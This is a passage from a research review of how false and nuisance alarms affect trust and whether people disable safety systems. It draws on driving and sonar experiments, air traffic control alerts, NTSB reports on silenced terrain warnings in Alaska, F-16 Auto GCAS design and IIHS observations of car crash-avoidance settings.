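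Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, tested what a single false alarm does. Eighty people drove for about half an hour in a motorway simulator and received three messages asking them to make way for an emergency vehicle. On two occasions the vehicle arrived about 18 seconds later, and on the other it never came. Half of the drivers received the false alert first, and the other half received it second. The team measured how many seconds each driver held up the emergency vehicle:

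| Group | First real emergency vehicle | Second real emergency vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| False alert first | 8.45 s | 3.95 s |
| True alert first | 1.58 s | 3.6 s |

Drivers who had received one false alarm delayed the first real vehicle almost seven seconds longer than drivers who had received none. By the next real vehicle, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Weibull and colleagues conclude that drivers cope well with a false alarm if they have already experienced a true one.

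By then, however, both groups had received one false alert. No group received only true alerts, so the experiment can't show whether the remaining delay of nearly four seconds was a lasting effect of the false alert. In an earlier study by the same team, drivers who received false warnings moved over less promptly than drivers who received only true ones.

### When false alarms made little difference

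Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 people from a university community, with an average age of 20, to find mines in sonar images. A detection system drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. It raised false alarms on 12 per cent of the images without mines in one block, and on 24 per cent in another. Doubling the false-alarm rate did not significantly change the participants' trust.

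One reason may be that the system's alarms remained fairly accurate. The team kept the system's overall accuracy at 83 per cent, so the setting with more false alarms also missed fewer mines. Each block had 50 images with mines and 50 without. At the setting with fewer false alarms, 39 of 45 alarms were true (87 per cent), compared with 45 of 57 (79 per cent) at the other setting. Participants also received no feedback during these blocks, so many of them may not have known which alarms were false, and a false alarm was unlikely to reduce their trust if they didn't recognise it as false.

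Half of the participants knew in advance what the false-alarm rate would be. These participants trusted the system more than the others did, and their willingness to report a mine stayed about the same at both settings. Participants who had not been told the rate became more willing to report a mine when the system raised more alarms, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. Neither group gained much from the system's help. With practice, participants were right 84 per cent of the time on their own, compared with 81 and 82 per cent with the system's help.

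People also follow aids that are less accurate than they are. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, gave 80 students a simulated quality-control task, designed so that an unaided person would be right about 80 per cent of the time. Half of the students had an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time, and the other half had one that was right 70 per cent of the time. The students followed the better aid too little, but they also followed the worse one, which they should have ignored.

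Students who trusted their aid more relied on it more, as the main account predicts. Their confidence in their own judgement made no measurable difference to how much they relied on it. Telling students after each decision whether they had been right increased their use of the better aid but did not stop them from using the worse one. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat an aid as a teammate and share the work with it, without working out which of them is more accurate.

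Several driving-simulator studies also conflict with a simple cry-wolf effect. Song and Wolfe cite studies in which compliance stayed about the same at different false-alarm rates, and others in which drivers braked sooner with an imperfect warning than with none, even when more than 20 per cent of the warnings were false. In a 2019 simulator study by Fu and colleagues, false alarms had an advantage, because drivers who had learned to ignore an oversensitive system were less affected when it missed a real hazard.

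Song and Wolfe suggest that people may tolerate a certain number of false alarms in a session before they stop listening. The simulator studies that found steady compliance had eight or fewer false alarms, while Song and Wolfe's own study had at least 20. Weibull and colleagues cite evidence that drivers instead change their behaviour once most of the alarms are false. To test these explanations against each other, an experiment would have to vary the number and the proportion of false alarms separately.

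### Air traffic controllers and real alerts

False alarms have also been studied outside the laboratory, in air traffic control, where radar displays give controllers a conflict alert when two aircraft seem about to come closer than the rules allow. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 of these alerts from US centres that handle aircraft between airports. Forty-five per cent were false, and the rate at individual centres ranged from 28 to 58 per cent. A conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, reports 497 alerts from five centres, 47 per cent of them false.

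Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that air traffic controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more true alerts or answered them later, as would be expected from a cry-wolf effect. Controllers at those centres did leave more alerts unanswered, but the extra ones did not appear to be true alerts. Many controllers had already changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded.

An earlier study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), also found that controllers anticipate alerts. It reviewed 607 conflict alerts from 22 facilities. When controllers took action on an aircraft, they did so before the alert 67 per cent of the time. They did not respond to 62 per cent of the alerts at centres handling aircraft between airports, and 44 per cent at facilities nearer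 to airports. None of those unanswered alerts led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a loss of the required separation.

The two studies nevertheless made opposite recommendations. Wickens and colleagues saw no need to change the alert algorithm substantially, whereas Allendoerfer and colleagues wanted the FAA to make fewer nuisance alerts a top priority. The FAA study estimated that 81 to 87 per cent of conflict alerts were nuisances, almost twice the share that Wickens and colleagues called false, but it counted alerts about real conflicts that the controller was already resolving. A shorter paper, *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), put the unnecessary share at 62 and 44 per cent, the same as the shares that received no response.

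Wickens and colleagues have more direct evidence than Allendoerfer and colleagues on whether false alerts make air traffic controllers respond worse. Allendoerfer and colleagues acknowledge that their own data don't show how nuisance alerts affected performance, and they base their concern about this on research from other fields. But Wickens and colleagues' comparison of a handful of centres can't rule out a small effect, and the centres may have differed in other ways, such as how busy they were.

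The result also may not apply where almost every alert is false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 315 conflict alerts recorded over 11 months in West African upper airspace. Experts judged 313 of them to be false, or more than 150 false alerts for each true one. The US centres had about one false alert for each true one.

### What might explain the differences

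Air traffic controllers can check an alert against the radar display they are already watching, which shows whether two aircraft are converging, so they don't have to take the alert on trust. Wickens and colleagues found that when a conflict was harder to visualise, controllers complied less with the alert and depended more on the system to warn them. The student pilots and drone operators had to interrupt demanding work to check an alert, which may be why false alarms changed their behaviour more.

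The cost of responding also matters. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is true, *M* the cost of ignoring a real hazard and *F* the cost of responding unnecessarily. If the person has no other information, responding is worthwhile when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

which is the same as *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). Wiczorek and Meyer's students gained ten points for a right decision and lost ten for a wrong one. The two errors were equally costly, so an alarm was worth following only if it was more likely than not to be true. If missing a hazard costs 1,000 times as much as braking unnecessarily, it is worth braking even when only one alarm in 1,000 is true.

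When air traffic controllers responded to a conflict alert, they gave information about nearby traffic to 91 per cent of the aircraft involved but told only about a third to change course. Giving information takes a few seconds on the radio, whereas a new course creates more work and may cause another conflict.

Results from experiments on warnings may not carry over to shields. A driver can avoid the cost *F* by ignoring a false warning, but a shield imposes it every time it brakes unnecessarily.

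People are more forgiving of an alarm when they understand why it sounded. Song and Wolfe describe research that separates false alarms, which have no apparent cause, from unnecessary alarms, which have a plausible one. A warning about a pedestrian who stops at the kerb is unnecessary, but the driver can see what triggered it. Unnecessary alarms reduce compliance less than false alarms do, and drivers rate the systems that produce them more favourably. Some simulator studies may have found little cry-wolf effect because participants assumed the false alarms had a plausible cause.

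Weibull and colleagues gave their drivers no such explanation. On real roads, an emergency vehicle may fail to appear because its crew chose a different route. A driver who knew that might be less likely to conclude that the system was broken.

### From ignoring an alarm to switching it off

The four laboratory studies by Song and Wolfe, Weibull and colleagues, Knocton and colleagues, and Wiczorek and Meyer did not give participants an off switch, and none of their systems took control. Participants could follow or ignore a beep, a message, a box on an image or a coloured bar. The cockpit and drone experiments also tested only alerts, and none of these studies involved a shield around a learned controller.

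The number of people who ignored a warning is not a reliable basis for estimating how many would disable a shield. Some people may leave a warning on because it is easy to ignore, while others may switch off a loud one that they would otherwise have obeyed.

The conditions in the laboratory also differ greatly from everyday use. The shares of true alarms below follow from each study's design:

| Study | Alarms that were true | How often a hazard was present | Time with the alarm |
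|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Wolfe, second experiment | 80% or 50% | Half of the videos | 200 videos |
| Weibull and colleagues | 67% | Twice per drive | About half an hour |
| Knocton and colleagues | 87% or 79% | Half of the images | 200 images |
| Wiczorek and Meyer | 90% or 70% | Half of the products | 280 products, including practice |

At least half of the alarms were true in every case. The share of true alarms can be far lower for a monitor that guards against a rare hazard. It was 2.7 per cent in the earlier example of one hazard per 1,000 hours. No participant went months without a true alarm, so these studies can't show how much people would still trust a monitor after that long.

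Studies of people who still use a system can mislead in the opposite direction. Song and Wolfe point out that drivers on the road can choose whether to use a warning, and those who keep it probably believe it is reliable. A survey of how those drivers respond would leave out everyone who had already switched it off.

Researchers have long known that some people disable alarms. In 1988 Robert Sorkin published an article called "Why are people turning off our alarms?" Allendoerfer and colleagues describe an air traffic facility where, in the 1990s, somebody had muffled the speaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape, presumably, they write, because staff found the sound too disruptive. According to the review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, hospital staff in some studies deliberately disabled or avoided alarms because earlier experience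 had left nurses exhausted. These cases show that people do sometimes reach the last step in the cry-wolf account, disabling the alarm, but they don't show how often this happens.

Operators may not silence alarms even when they have an official way to do so. Air traffic controllers can suppress an individual alert with a keyboard or trackball, but Allendoerfer and colleagues report that controllers and supervisors worry about being blamed if aircraft then come too close. Many alerts also end within moments, so waiting takes less effort than suppressing them. A controller may therefore leave an alert on without trusting it.

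## Do pilots leave terrain protection switched on?

Some pilots in Alaska have flown with their terrain warnings silenced most of the time. When a Cessna 208B crashed near Saint Mary's in November 2013, its warning computer had logged 12,206 operating hours, with the terrain alerts off for 9,277 of them (76 per cent). *Collision with Terrain, Promech Air, Inc., de Havilland DHC-3, N270PA, Ketchikan, Alaska* (2017), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), includes this figure.

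These systems guard against controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground without noticing the danger in time. The Alaskan aircraft carried a device that only warns the pilot, while the US Air Force's F-16s have Auto GCAS, the shield that takes control and pulls the aircraft up. Pilots can switch off either one, but the designers of Auto GCAS began by measuring what pilots would tolerate.

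### Alerts that begin above the legal minimum

A terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) compares an aircraft's position and predicted path with a stored map of the ground. The NTSB's *Collision with Terrain, Hageland Aviation Services, Inc., dba Ravn Connect Flight 3153* (2018) describes the TAWS in one of Hageland's Cessnas. The system played a spoken "caution terrain" alert about a minute before the aircraft would reach dangerous terrain and a "pull up" alert about 30 seconds before. Each alert repeated until the danger had passed.

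Under the federal standard for its class of equipment, the unit also gave alerts whenever the aircraft was less than 700 feet above the ground in cruising flight, unless it was near an airport. But federal rules and Hageland's own manual allowed its pilots to fly as low as 500 feet by day in clear conditions, so a pilot cruising legally at 600 feet would hear continuous alerts.

Hageland's pilots often had reason to fly that low. The company released about 55,000 flights a year, and more than two-thirds of its destinations lacked the weather reports, radio coverage or other facilities needed for flying on instruments. Pilots flying to those places therefore had to stay below the clouds, which were frequently too low for them to cruise above 700 feet.

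Most of these alerts were nuisances, not false alarms. The ground was less than 700 feet away and the unit was working as designed, but the pilot could see the ground and was flying that low on purpose. The alerts also gave the pilot very little information, because "Pull up" could sound for most of a flight over flat land, and the warning for a mountain was the same.

At the NTSB's hearing, Hageland's chief pilot said there was nothing "inherently unsafe" about flying at 500 feet. She opposed raising the company's minimum altitude because hundreds of other operators used the same one and the equipment standard didn't match the flying rules. The NTSB answered that Hageland could raise its minimum, even though it could not change when the alerts began. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could also have exempted an airline from carrying the equipment, but no airline had requested this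 by February 2018.

### A switch that stays where the pilot leaves it

Hageland's pilots could stop the alerts with a "terrain inhibit" switch. Pressing it put the warning computer on standby and turned off every spoken and visual alert. The switch latched mechanically, so the alerts stayed off until somebody pressed it again, even if the weather worsened or the aircraft approached a mountain. A white lamp stayed lit as a reminder that the alerts were off.

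The maker provided the switch for landings at airports missing from the unit's database, and told pilots in its guide not to engage it in normal operations. Hageland had no written policy. Its managers said pilots could silence the alerts in clear conditions if they could see they were not about to hit anything, but the company had no rule about when to turn the alerts back on.

Pilots made up their own rules for restoring the alerts. One of the company's check pilots, who tested other pilots, said she restored them after finishing the descent checklist, although the checklist didn't mention them. She advised colleagues to keep a hand by the switch until they had passed the terrain, then restore the alerts before moving that hand away. Another pilot, who used the switch when approaching airports missing from the database, restored the alerts after landing.

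All these methods depend on remembering to do something later, which psychologists call prospective memory. The NTSB cites research showing that pilots often forget such tasks when busy or interrupted. The chief pilot thought the white lamp was "very, very difficult to ignore". But the NTSB argued that a lamp lit on most flights can become a nuisance itself, and that pilots may stop looking at it.

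A pilot could also take over an aircraft with the alerts already off. The check pilot thought this might have happened to her, though she couldn't recall the details. The manufacturer recommended a self-test before every flight, which would have revealed a silenced unit. Hageland tested the unit only before the first flight of the day, and its cockpit checklist did not include the test.

The 76 per cent figure for the aircraft lost in 2013 could therefore mean that pilots silenced the alerts deliberately on flight after flight, or that some of them left the switch engaged for the next crew. The total hours don't distinguish between the two. The figure also covers only one aircraft, so it doesn't show how common the practice was across the fleet.

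### Two fatal accidents

On 25 June 2015, a floatplane operated by Promech Air was taking cruise-ship passengers back to Ketchikan when it struck a mountain that was probably hidden by cloud. The pilot and all eight passengers died. He had probably confused two similarly shaped mountains and turned west after the first instead of the second.

On 2 October 2016, a Hageland Cessna flying from Quinhagak to Togiak hit a ridge about 2,300 feet above sea level, killing both pilots and their only passenger. The plane had flown 500 to 700 feet above the ground for most of the flight and had probably entered cloud by the time it reached the ridge.

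The evidence that the alerts were off is much stronger for the Promech accident:

| Evidence | Promech, 2015 | Hageland, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Alerts off at impact | Lost, because the impact damaged the memory chip |
| Switch in the wreckage | In the "inhibit" position | Not engaged, but the impact may have moved it |
| Other evidence | A passenger's photograph shows the switch in the "inhibit" position during the flight | Hageland pilots routinely silenced the alerts, which would otherwise have sounded for most of the flight |
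| NTSB's conclusion | Alerts off | Alerts "likely" off for most or all of the flight |

In the Promech case, investigators could not tell whether the pilot had turned the alerts off or had failed to check that they were on. His colleagues told the NTSB that water landings and low sightseeing flights caused frequent nuisance alerts, which they sometimes silenced. Promech's floatplanes could legally cruise over water at 500 feet, so they had the same mismatch as Hageland's aircraft.

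In the Hageland case, a second company aircraft left the same airport within minutes of the first and followed a similar route before turning away from the bad weather. One of its crew testified that they had silenced their alerts while flying at around 700 feet.

The maker of Hageland's warning unit simulated the accident flight with the alerts on. The unit sounded "pull up" for most of the flight. Near the ridge, it gave a caution 46 seconds before impact and a "pull up" warning 36 seconds before, which the NTSB judged was enough time to avoid the crash.

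That result depends on an assumed flight path. The aircraft's tracker reported its position only every six minutes, and the last report came about four minutes before the crash, so nobody knows exactly when the aircraft climbed. The alerts might also have helped less than the 36 seconds suggest, because by then the crew would already have heard "pull up" for much of the flight and would have had to recognise that this time it was urgent.

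Neither investigation found that the silenced alerts were the main cause. The NTSB's *Crash of Ravn Connect Flight 3153* gives the probable cause as the crew's decision to continue into worsening visibility and their failure to climb or turn away immediately. It lists Hageland's routine use of the switch and poor guidance on restoring the alerts as a contributing factor. In the Promech case, the NTSB also found that schedule pressure and a company culture that tolerated flying in hazardous weather influenced the pilot.

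The NTSB found silenced alerts in other fatal Alaskan collisions, including one at Aleknagik in 2010 and one involving a SeaPort Airlines aircraft in July 2015. However, a list of crashes can't show that turning off the alerts made a crash more likely. If aircraft on these routes flew with their alerts off 76 per cent of the time, about three-quarters of the aircraft that crashed would have had them off even if the alerts made no difference. Measuring the effect would also require knowing how often the alerts were off on flights that landed safely.

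Even so, silencing the alerts was probably dangerous. The pilots turned them off when they could see the ground. In the accidents the NTSB examined, visibility then worsened, and the aircraft hit terrain with the alerts still off.

### What the authorities changed

The NTSB can recommend changes to the FAA but cannot order them. It addressed the problem in three recommendations:

| Recommendation | What it asks the FAA to do | Response |
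|---|---|---|
| A-17-35 (2017) | Reduce nuisance alerts while keeping effective protection, for single-engine commercial aircraft that often fly below the alert height | The FAA promised a review. In April 2018 the NTSB classed the recommendation as open, with an acceptable response, and repeated it |
| A-18-14 (2018) | Work with operators to explain the risks, reduce nuisance alerts, and set procedures for testing, silencing and restoring them | The FAA sent operators a notice in March 2023 |
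| A-18-15 (2018) | Change the equipment standard so that silenced alerts don't stay off indefinitely | The 2023 notice does not address it |

A revised equipment standard that took effect in August 2017 partly deals with the mismatch by lowering the cruising alert height from 700 to 500 feet. It applies only to new models, so it did not change units already in aircraft. Even with a new unit, a pilot flying at the legal minimum could set off the alert by dropping a few feet.

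The FAA's 2023 notice, *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS) Nuisance Alerts*, warns that continuous alerts distract pilots and that routine use of the switch makes them complacent. It advises operators to check that their training covers the switch, but it has no legal force. Its summary of A-18-14 omits the request to reduce nuisance alerts, so the notice addresses how pilots use the switch but not why they want to use it.

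Vertical's *FAA notice returns attention to TAWS nuisance alerts* notes that the FAA's notice doesn't describe good procedures. The magazine suggests this may be because there is no clear agreement on how to use TAWS in low visual flight. Engineers originally developed the equipment for instrument flight, when being close to the ground always means the aircraft has left its proper path, but pilots on low visual flights are close to the ground on purpose.

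A committee at RTCA (2020), which writes technical standards for aircraft equipment, also considered the problem, particularly for Alaskan operators. Its members planned to visit these operators in the autumn or winter because the summer flying season was too busy. The committee's recommendation was due in May 2020.

Following A-18-15 without A-17-35 might not achieve much. If the switch released itself after ten minutes, a crew cruising at 600 feet on a flight as long as Hageland's (about 24 minutes) would have to press it again at least twice to keep the alerts quiet. The protection would return if the crew forgot, which is the aim, but a crew that found the alerts distracting might press the switch again out of habit.

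Hageland added a step to its approach and landing checklist for pilots to turn the terrain alerts back on. This should stop them from leaving the alerts off for the next crew, but it doesn't help a pilot who flies into cloud before reaching that checklist.

### An automatic recovery that waits

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes how Auto GCAS works. It uses the F-16's navigation system to locate the aircraft on a digital terrain map, then compares the aircraft's projected path with a profile of the ground ahead. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity (5 g), and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

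Work on Auto GCAS began in 1984. The first version used a radar altimeter to judge how close the ground was, and engineers replaced the altimeter with a terrain map in the early 1990s. The programme was short of money until 2003, when the US Secretary of Defense ordered the armed services to halve their accidents. A study in 2005–06 found that the rate of controlled flight into terrain had not changed despite numerous ground-warning systems, and concluded that fighter aircraft could meet the target only with Auto GCAS.

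Niedober and colleagues name three weaknesses of warning systems: they produce so many nuisance alerts that pilots turn them off, they don't help a pilot who is unconscious or disoriented, and even an attentive pilot may misunderstand the warning or carry out the wrong manoeuvre. Automatic recovery solves the last two problems, but it could give pilots more reason to turn the system off, since it takes control away from them.

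The designers therefore gave Auto GCAS three aims, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

Avoiding collisions comes last, although it is the system's purpose. If Auto GCAS could prevent a kind of crash only by regularly interrupting normal flying, this order favours leaving the pilot alone. The designers accepted that it would not prevent every crash. They aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the kinds of accident that had happened in the past, according to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015).

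### The nuisance budget

To follow the second aim, the designers needed to know how early a recovery could start without pilots objecting. They called this allowance the nuisance budget. It starts when an automatic recovery would no longer seem too early to pilots, and ends at the last moment when the aircraft could still pull up and miss the ground.

The budget was 1.5 seconds, the limit found in the test flights in which pilots pulled up at the edge of their comfort. Their anxiety ratings showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Niedober and colleagues date a flight-test effort on the nuisance criterion to 1997, after the 1995 study of pilots' comfort limits.

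Earlier designers had looked for a limit in feet. A simplified example shows why seconds work better. Suppose an F-16 flies at 800 feet per second (about 545 mph) and pulls up at 5 g, ignoring the time it needs to roll level and build up the pull:

| | 30-degree dive | 5-degree dive |
|---|---|---|
| Height lost per second before the pull-up | 400 ft | 70 ft |
| Height lost during the pull-up | 650 ft | 19 ft |
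| Height lost in 1.5 seconds before the pull-up | 600 ft | 105 ft |
| Greatest height at which a recovery would not be a nuisance | 1,250 ft | About 125 ft |

A fixed limit of 1,250 feet would suit the steep dive. In the shallow dive, it would start the recovery almost 18 seconds before the last possible moment. A limit of 125 feet would suit the shallow dive but would start the recovery far too late in the steep one, where the aircraft needs 650 feet to pull up.

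The 1.5-second budget also limits how inaccurate the system can be. Auto GCAS has to start its recovery a little early in case the terrain map, the sensors or its prediction of the pull-up is wrong, and all of these allowances have to fit within that time. In the shallow dive they can add up to only 105 feet, so a poor terrain map would force the designers to choose between nuisance recoveries and a risk of hitting the ground.

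Hageland's warning unit needed much more time than an automatic recovery does, because a pilot had to hear the alert, understand it and act. An automatic recovery can start almost at the last moment, which avoids many nuisance interventions.

### What the test pilots said

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Pilots can turn Auto GCAS on or off during operations, so the researchers wanted to know what made them trust it. The interviews lasted 20 minutes to an hour, and the team looked for common themes in the transcripts.

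Pilots trusted Auto GCAS mainly because it had proved able to avoid false alarms. Above all, they did not want automation to interfere with their mission, and they became much more willing to accept the system once that worry had eased. They also trusted it because it had been reliable in tests and because its wings-level pull-up was the manoeuvre they had learned in training.

The display also helped, because pilots can see a recovery coming. Two arrows (chevrons) move towards each other as the aircraft approaches the point where Auto GCAS will act. The system's design assumes that pilots will fly as they did before they had it, but Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could also use the arrows to judge how close to the ground they can safely fly, and take greater risks as a result.

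Niedober and colleagues asked test pilots and engineers how much automation they would accept. The most popular answer, chosen by 65 per cent of the pilots and 80 per cent of the 15 engineers, was a system that does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. Most of the test pilots were willing to give up control, at least for this purpose.

These studies are less informative about ordinary F-16 pilots. Test pilots had seen the system work in demanding trials, whereas a squadron pilot may simply find it installed. The 1.5-second limit also came from test flights, so the pilots' approval may show mainly that the designers had tuned the system well for test pilots. Several of the researchers also worked for the Air Force or NASA, which led the development of Auto GCAS.

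The interviews measured attitudes, not behaviour. Lyons and colleagues don't report how often anyone turned the system off, how often it acted needlessly in squadron service, or how many pilots gave each reason for trusting it. The researchers ranked false alarms as the main reason based on their own interpretation of the interviews.

To find out how many pilots leave Auto GCAS on, the Air Force would need the switch position from ordinary flights. The rescue of the unconscious student in May 2016 shows what the system can do when it is on, but a count of such rescues would leave out any pilot who switched it off and crashed. That flight would appear in the accident figures instead.

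### Did fewer false alarms make pilots accept it?

It is tempting to conclude that pilots silenced TAWS because it raised too many needless alerts and accepted Auto GCAS because it raised few. But the two cases differ in many other ways:

| | Terrain warnings in Alaska | Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Response to danger | Voice and lights | Automatic roll and pull-up |
| When it acts | About 60 and 30 seconds before terrain, and below 700 ft in cruising flight | Within 1.5 seconds of the last possible recovery |
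| Pilots studied | Commercial pilots on commuter and sightseeing flights | Military test pilots |
| Evidence about use | Recorded hours, switch positions and testimony | Surveys and interviews |

Any of these differences could have affected how pilots responded. The test pilots said that a familiar manoeuvre, a helpful display and a long series of demonstrations also increased their trust in Auto GCAS, but because they had all three, the interviews can't show how much each contributed. The comparison also doesn't establish that F-16 pilots switch their system off less often, because the evidence from Alaska is about what pilots did and the evidence on Auto GCAS is about what pilots said.

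An automatic recovery system can make nuisance interventions even if it waits before acting. NASA's related software also waits, but Hook, Urban and colleagues replayed light-aircraft flights and found that it would have activated about twice an hour, often while pilots practised landings. These pilots, like those flying low in Alaska, are close to the ground on purpose.

The Alaskan evidence also does not show why needless alerts led pilots to use the switch. The NTSB cites the cry-wolf effect, but a pilot may silence a voice that keeps repeating "pull up" because it is distracting, even if she would still believe it near a mountain. The check pilot who told colleagues to restore the alerts as soon as they had passed the terrain evidently still thought they were worth having. If distraction is the main problem, an alert that sounded once and then stayed quiet might keep some pilots from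 using the switch.

Even so, needless alerts are a convincing explanation for what happened in Alaska. Promech's pilots said they used the switch because of them, and Hageland's managers and pilots gave similar accounts. At Hageland, the alerts would have been nearly continuous at heights where its pilots often had to fly. The test pilots' concern about false alarms also supports this explanation, although it comes from a very different kind of flying.

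The change in the equipment standard allows a better test. An airline with the older 700-foot units in some aircraft and the newer 500-foot units in others could assign the same pilots to both, on the same routes, and compare how long the alerts stay off. The computer in the aircraft lost in 2013 recorded how long its alerts were off. If pilots silenced the newer units far less, the airline could attribute most of the difference to the needless alerts between 500 and 700 feet.

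## Do drivers leave crash-avoidance systems switched on?

Researchers who checked cars brought in for service found that most drivers had left their crash-avoidance systems on. In surveys, however, many drivers say they switch these systems off. Both can be true, because a driver who sometimes switches a system off may have it on when the car is checked. All of this evidence concerns systems that back up a human driver, not a learned controller.

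### What observers found at dealerships

*Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) describes the largest recent check of this kind. The researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers. From August to October 2023, observers at ten dealerships around Washington, DC, recorded each car's settings after its owner dropped it off. The cars were Fords, Hondas, Hyundais, Kias, Mazdas and Volvos from model years 2017 to 2023. The observers checked only systems that keep their last setting when the car restarts.

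| System | Cars checked | Share switched on | Range by manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | 293 | 93% | 86% to 100% |
| Lane-departure warning or prevention | 2,384 | 87% | 56% to 99% |
| Visual speed warning | 1,214 | 70% | 22% to 90% |
| Audible speed warning | 763 | 14% | 2% to 87% |

A lane-departure warning alerts a driver who drifts out of the lane without signalling. Lane-departure prevention also steers slightly, or brakes the wheels on one side, to bring the car back.

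The braking sample is small because most newer cars from these manufacturers either no longer let the driver switch the braking off or turn it back on at the next start. The 93 per cent therefore describes only about one car in eight, and those cars are unusual. Ninety-six of them were Ford F-150 pickups, which have a lasting off setting because owners may attach equipment such as a snowplough to the front bumper. The braking was off in 14 per cent of the F-150s, and those trucks were more than half of all the vehicles in the sample with the braking off. Some of their owners may have had a plough. About one in twenty Hyundai and Kia drivers had also turned the braking off but kept the collision warning on.

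An earlier IIHS team made similar observations of cars from nine manufacturers in 2016. It found forward collision warning, with or without automatic braking, switched on in 93 per cent of cars, and lane systems in 51 per cent. The comparable 2023 figure for front crash prevention, including cars with only the warning on, is 96 per cent. So most drivers already left front crash prevention on in 2016, and the large change was in lane systems.

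Part of that change comes from the choice of cars. The observers spent twice as long at each Mazda and Volvo dealership as at the others, and these two makes supplied 60 per cent of the 2023 sample. Lane systems were on in 99 per cent of the Mazdas and 93 per cent of the Volvos, but in only 73 per cent of cars from the other four makes. That is still well above the 2016 figure, and use of lane-departure prevention also rose within Ford, Honda and Volvo, the three makes with more than a handful of cars in both years.

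### Steering correction, vibration and menus

Between the 2016 and 2023 observations, the share of cars with a lane system that could correct a drift by themselves rose from 44 to 99 per cent. In 2016, these cars were 35 per cent more likely to have the system on than cars that only gave warnings.

If drivers mainly objected to losing control, they should have switched off the steering correction more often than the warning. But a lane correction is a small movement of the wheel, much easier to overrule than an emergency stop, and it helps the driver steer back into the lane, which a warning does not do.

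The 2023 data add little on this point. Cox and colleagues calculate that cars with steering correction were 54 per cent more likely to have their lane system on, but only 22 cars lacked the correction. Of these, all 12 Mazdas had the warning on and one of the ten Hyundais did, so the estimate depends heavily on the Hyundais. Ford drivers also seem to have preferred the warning, which was on by itself in 42 per cent of their vehicles, while the correction was on in 35 per cent.

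Switching from sound to vibration probably helped too. In the 2016 observation, lane alerts that vibrated the seat or steering wheel were 16 per cent more likely to be on than audible ones. In a large field test that Cox and colleagues cite, drivers who could choose preferred a vibrating seat to a beep by nine to one, and they kept the lane warning on twice as much as drivers of another car that could only beep. Beeps may also seem more urgent than the situation deserves, which research links to annoyance.

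In 2023, use of lane systems was lowest in the two makes that relied mainly on sound, Hyundai (63 per cent) and Kia (56 per cent). Ford and Honda, which use vibration, had rates of 78 and 75 per cent. But after Cox and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the makes, such as the cars' age and the layout of their controls, Honda's rate was no longer statistically distinguishable from Kia's, although the sample included only 41 Kias.

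Manufacturers have also moved the off setting from a button on the dashboard to a menu on the screen. Lane systems were on in 93 per cent of cars with a menu and 81 per cent of cars with a button. After adjustment, systems with a menu were 15 per cent more likely to be on. In IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), Cox says the new designs are "a little harder to turn off and a lot less annoying".

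Under the first explanation, the system is less annoying, so drivers have less reason to switch it off. Under the second, it is only harder to switch off, and some drivers may dislike it as much as before but never find the right menu. The figures can't separate these two groups, although both have a working lane system.

Mazda sold cars with each kind of control, so the controls can be compared within one make. Of its cars with steering correction, 452 had a button whose setting carried over when the car was restarted. Another 254 had the lasting setting in a menu, plus a button that suspended the system until the next start. The lane system was on in at least 99 per cent of both groups, so the menu made no apparent difference. But in the cars with a menu, observers recorded only the menu setting, so they would have counted the system as on even if the driver suspended it on every trip.

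Irritation might also build up with experience, but the evidence is mixed. Each additional 10,000 miles on the odometer was associated with a 2 per cent lower likelihood that the lane system was on, while each additional year of the vehicle's age was associated with a 2 per cent higher likelihood.

### Alerts that drivers may never have switched on

An audible speed warning can be off because the manufacturer delivered it that way, so the 14 per cent figure is not clear evidence that drivers reject these warnings. According to its manual, the 2017 Mazda CX-5 left the factory with the speed limit displayed and the warning off. Observers found that combination in 77 per cent of Mazdas, and the audible alert was on in only 2 per cent. If Mazda used the same factory setting on its other models, most of these drivers may never have opened the settings menu.

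The overall figure also depends mainly on Volvos, which were 580 of the 763 cars that could give an audible speed warning. The warning was on in 15 per cent of the Volvos. It was on in nine of the 11 Hyundais and seven of the eight Kias, but those numbers are too small to show much. Without the Volvos, the figure for visual warnings falls from 70 to about 42 per cent.

Of the drivers who used the audible warning, 53 per cent had set it to start at the speed limit itself, compared with about 70 per cent of drivers who used only the visual warning. In a separate IIHS survey, 80 per cent of drivers said they would accept an audible alert at 10 mph over the limit, but only 30 per cent at 1 or 2 mph over.

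The alert would be correct at either threshold, because the car would be speeding. Drivers were objecting to how strictly the system applied the limit, not to false alarms. Cox and colleagues suggest setting the threshold as a percentage of the speed limit. At 11 per cent over, alerts would start at about 28 mph on a 25 mph street and about 78 mph on a 70 mph motorway. This would give drivers some leeway at high speed without adding much risk to pedestrians.

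### What drivers say in surveys

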